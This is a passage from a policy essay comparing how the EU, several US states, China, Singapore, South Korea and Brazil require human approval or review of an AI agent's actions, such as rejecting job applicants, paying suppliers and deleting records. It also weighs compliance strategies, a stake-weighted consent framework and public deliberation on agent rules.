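None of these tests depends on where the model comes from, but the developer's terms can still matter. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Under those terms, a company using an OpenAI model would have needed a human to review all three rejections, even if no law required it.

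### Where the demands differ

Suppose the company has an office in each city and responds to complaints by adding a recruiter, who reads every application and gives the agent's score some weight. The main restrictions on solely automated decisions then no longer apply to the Paris and Shanghai applications. The Denver applicant keeps the right to an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a second review, because Colorado doesn't exempt a company merely for involving a human.

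The table compares the main rules for all four of the example agent's actions, assuming that each regime applies.

| Regime | Rejecting the applicant | Paying the new supplier €400 | Permanently deleting old records | Emailing an apology that admits fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Human beforehand, unless an exception applies | Payer authenticates, unless exempt | No general approval rule | No general approval rule |
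| Britain | Human review on request | Payer authenticates, unless exempt | No general approval rule | No general approval rule |
| Colorado | Human review on request, if commercially reasonable | Not covered | Not covered, but some records must stay | Not covered |
| California | Opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| China | Applicant can refuse a solely automated decision | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |
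| Singapore (voluntary) | Approval probably recommended | Approval recommended, possibly above a set amount | Approval recommended | Approval recommended |
| South Korea | System needs human supervision; applicant can refuse some decisions | Not covered | Normally not covered | Normally not covered |
| Brazil | Review on request, possibly by software | Not covered | Normally not covered | Normally not covered |

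None of these regimes forbids a company to ask a human first. The company can satisfy all of them on the rejection, the payment and the apology by adding approvals, so the differences mainly affect the cost of compliance.

Deletion is harder because the laws can require opposite things. Colorado requires records to be kept for at least three years, while France's data protection authority advises employers to keep an unsuccessful candidate's file for no more than two years after the last contact. If the agent deletes every application after two years, it may destroy records that Colorado requires, but if it keeps them all for three, it may hold the Parisian's file too long. Even a careful approver could get this wrong unless the request shows which law covers each file.

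The Denver applicant's case also involves a dispute between American authorities. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy on AI systems that developers steer towards undisclosed goals. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC does not accept compliance with state law as a defence to a federal charge of deception. The FTC also objects that Colorado's new Act could make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers. EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws and that obeying one isn't deceptive. The dispute affects how developers adjust their models more than whether a recruiter reads an application, so neither outcome seems likely to threaten human review.

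### Three ways to comply

The company could apply the strictest rule everywhere. Suppose it receives 3,000 applications a year, 300 of them from the three cities. At ten minutes each, reading all 3,000 takes 500 hours, compared with 50 hours for the 300. In return, the company doesn't need to work out which law protects whom, and applicants in Singapore get a human reader too. However, no single rule is strictest for keeping records, and the extra reading could tire recruiters enough to make their reviews worse.

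In 2018, Microsoft similarly extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, letting them see, correct, delete and move their data. This is only a partial precedent, because software can handle most such requests, while every human review takes someone's time.

A second option is to vary the agent's settings by place, which would save most of the 450 extra hours, but someone would have to keep the settings up to date. Colorado alone produced a new statute, two drafts of its rules and a final version between May and November 2026. The adopted rules become final only 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review, while the Act takes effect on 1 January. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months between publication and the first obligations. That request is easier to justify than most of the Chamber of Commerce's requests, because employers need time to train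 reviewers.

Location settings can also be wrong or seem unfair. Two people applying for the same vacancy might be treated differently because one lives in Denver and the other across the state line in Wyoming. The agent should at least ask where applicants live instead of guessing from their internet connection. Participants in the American and Indian forum that Meta described similarly wanted agents to ask about their preferences.

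In September 2024, LinkedIn began using members' data to train AI unless they opted out, but it initially excluded members in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. This default covered data use rather than approval of agents' actions, but it shows that a large company can apply different rules to users in different places.

The company could also keep the agent out of some decisions. The agent might schedule interviews and summarise applications but never score or reject anyone. This greatly reduces the legal risk, but it also gives up most of the time that automated screening would have saved. Anthropic took this approach to permanent deletions, which Claude in Chrome may not carry out for anyone. OpenAI initially went further with Operator, leaving out the EU and several neighbouring countries when it expanded the agent beyond the United States in February 2025. People there were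 not exposed to Operator's mistakes, but they also could not use it for harmless tasks.

For a company with a few hundred applicants, applying one strict rule everywhere is probably cheaper than tracking every law. For a company with hundreds of thousands, varying the settings to match local law would save enough reading time to easily cover the legal fees.

### Who ought to decide?

Legislators have the best claim to set the rule when the loss falls on someone outside the company. They can bind an employer that would save money by loosening its own rule, and voters can remove them. Colorado's rulemaking also gave outsiders a chance to influence the trigger. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) reports that the state asked the public which of two standards for "materially influence" it should adopt. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making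 Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General promised to post written comments online, and anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's publication.

But commenters are self-selected, and businesses can pay people to write comments for them. Legislators also answer only to their own voters, and the Paris applicant can't vote in Singapore. Many people also doubt that politicians decide well. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The sample wasn't nationally representative. Low trust in politicians also doesn't make a company's authority more legitimate.

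The argument for letting deployers decide is that they know their own operations. The example company knows which suppliers are new, can measure how often its reviewers catch errors, and can correct a bad approval trigger in an afternoon. It also has good reason to choose carefully, since it usually bears the loss from a mistaken payment or apology. It has less reason to be careful about rejections, because it rarely learns which ones were mistakes.

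Users can best judge how much interruption they will tolerate to protect their own money or privacy, and no legislator could set that limit well for everyone. But a recruiter's impatience with approval prompts is a poor reason to let an agent assess someone's job application without a person reading it.

Model developers see failures across millions of sessions and can block an action in every country at once. Most participants in an earlier survey by the Collective Intelligence Project held the builders of AI primarily accountable, not users or regulators, and it would be odd to hold developers accountable without giving them a say. However, developers profit when their agents seem fast and convenient, and they don't know whether a particular €400 invoice is normal. People in Paris and Shanghai also didn't elect them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents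 are reliable and secure, which is a reason not to let any one party decide alone.

The people affected bear the loss, and they may know things the company doesn't, such as the reason for a career gap. But they are hard to identify in advance, and their interests conflict. For example, each of 300 applicants for a job may want a careful review of their own application and quick decisions on the others.

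### Consent in proportion to what people stand to lose

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, offers a way to combine these claims. The axiom is that no one should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorise, and that people's standing should depend on their stake in the outcome. A decision counts as authorised when

sum of the stakes of those who consent ≥ θ × sum of all stakes

where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The axiom itself requires θ = 1, so everyone with a stake must agree. Farzulla treats majority rules as practical relaxations of the principle, not versions of it.

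In the earlier invented example, a wrong rejection cost the applicant €2,000 and the company €50. If these are their stakes in a rule that lets the agent reject applicants without human review, the company has 50 / 2,050, or about 2.4%, of the total, so its agreement alone falls far short of a majority. For the €400 payment, the company bears essentially the whole loss, so its consent is enough.

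This explains why a company may set its own approval trigger for payments but has a weaker claim to set one for rejections. But the result depends heavily on how one measures the stakes. Suppose an economist argues that the applicant would soon find a similar job and loses only €40. The company then has 50 / 90, or about 56%, of the combined stake and could authorise the rule by simple majority over the applicant's objection.

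Farzulla recommends calculating the margin between the consenting share and the threshold under every plausible set of stakes. Under a majority rule, the margin here runs from about −48 to +6 percentage points. Because this range includes zero, whether the consenting share meets the threshold depends on an unresolved choice about stakes. Requiring unanimity avoids that problem, but it gives a veto to anyone with even a tiny stake, so one applicant out of 300 could stop the company from using the agent at all.

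Applicants could consent in advance to the procedure instead of to their own rejection, but ticking "I agree to automated screening" is weak evidence of consent if the only alternative is not applying. Farzulla similarly argues that someone who picks the least bad of several imposed options hasn't authorised the decision to offer only those options. A lack of complaints from rejected applicants wouldn't show that they accept the rule either, because silence doesn't count as consent.

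The framework therefore clarifies the disagreement, but someone must still decide whose losses count, how large they are and what threshold to use. Farzulla acknowledges that the framework also needs separate limits for rights that nobody may trade away. Otherwise, many small benefits could outweigh one person's right to a human decision.

### Asking the public

One way to make such choices is to ask a representative group of people after giving them time to learn about the issue. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 attempt that used proposals from Colorado's 2024 Act. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 to help tell whether opinions changed because of the discussions or because of events in the news. The legislature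 replaced the Act seven months later, which shows how quickly the law under discussion can change.

Other forums have discussed agents directly. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports on separate deliberations by representative samples from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa. Participants viewed agents positively but wanted control over their interactions, and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks alone if they couldn't see what was happening. These results are broadly consistent with those of the American and Indian forum.

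Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project draft a constitution for AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's suggestions. The researchers kept statements with broad support across two groups that tended to vote differently, then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The two models performed similarly in tests of mathematics and language understanding, and the public's model showed less social bias.

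A developer can therefore put public input into practice without making its model less capable. But the selection method favoured agreement, so it left out principles on which the groups disagreed, such as those about whether individual liberty should come before collective welfare. If the same method were used to decide which agent actions need human approval, it might produce a clear rule about deleting databases but none about how much an applicant's loss should count.

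These forums also have limited authority. Meta, one of the companies behind the American and Indian forum, describes its results as feedback, which a company doesn't have to follow. The forums also mostly asked people to imagine using an agent. People who had recently applied for jobs might give different answers about rejections, but a panel of them would also need to include employers, who pay for the reviews.

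### Should some approvals be required everywhere?

The first argument for a common minimum is that harm can cross borders. The Paris applicant may fall outside the GDPR, and Singapore's guidance isn't binding, so a company might have no legal duty to involve a human when it rejects applicants from abroad. Even if the GDPR applied, a French regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU. If Singapore and France had both adopted the same minimum, a regulator in Singapore could enforce it.

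This is a good argument for cooperation, but cooperation doesn't require identical rules. Countries could agree to apply the law of the place where the affected person lives, as Colorado partly does, and to help enforce one another's decisions. China's rule would then still apply to the Shanghai applicant, and Colorado's would still apply to the Denver applicant.

Irreversible harm is a better reason for a uniform rule. A country that requires approval for too few actions can change its rule next year, but it can't recover records that agents have already destroyed. Waiting a day for approval is usually much less harmful than such a loss. But "irreversible" can describe almost any sent email, so a minimum standard based on that word alone would cover far too much. It would need to be limited to severe losses that fall on people who never accepted the risk. And since reviewers often miss dangerous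 actions, requiring backups in every country might protect records better than requiring approval.

Opponents of common minimums argue that they usually come from whoever has the largest market or writes the first draft. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because running separate versions would cost more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." A minimum designed in Europe might require individuals to approve decisions about their own medical care, even though some families expect to decide together. It could also require human review of loan decisions, which lenders in poorer countries might not be able to afford. Those lenders might then make fewer small loans without making them any fairer.

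These objections are strongest against detailed rules. A minimum could require agreement from a responsible person and let each country specify whether that is the patient, a relative or a doctor. The preference for being asked also doesn't seem uniquely European, judging by what people said in the forums in India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States, produced the Singapore Consensus. Its companion report includes human oversight among its ten principles for agents. But agreeing on that principle is much easier than agreeing on a list of actions, and contributors from 13 countries can't speak for the other 180 or so.

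Even without a common minimum for human approval, one culture's view of when people should be asked can spread to others through an agent's default settings. A small business in Lagos that installs an American agent gets the developer's defaults and may never change them. The business had even less influence over those defaults than it would have had over a treaty setting a common minimum.

A narrow shared minimum therefore seems defensible. Countries could require human agreement before an agent permanently destroys the only copy of records that other people depend on, and let local law determine who gives it. That would cover the example agent's deletion if the company had no backup, but not the €400 payment or the apology. Rejecting a job applicant is harder to include, because countries disagree about whether a human must decide beforehand or only reconsider on request. Until they agree,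 applying the law where the applicant lives would at least prevent the company from selecting a rule through the location of its head office.
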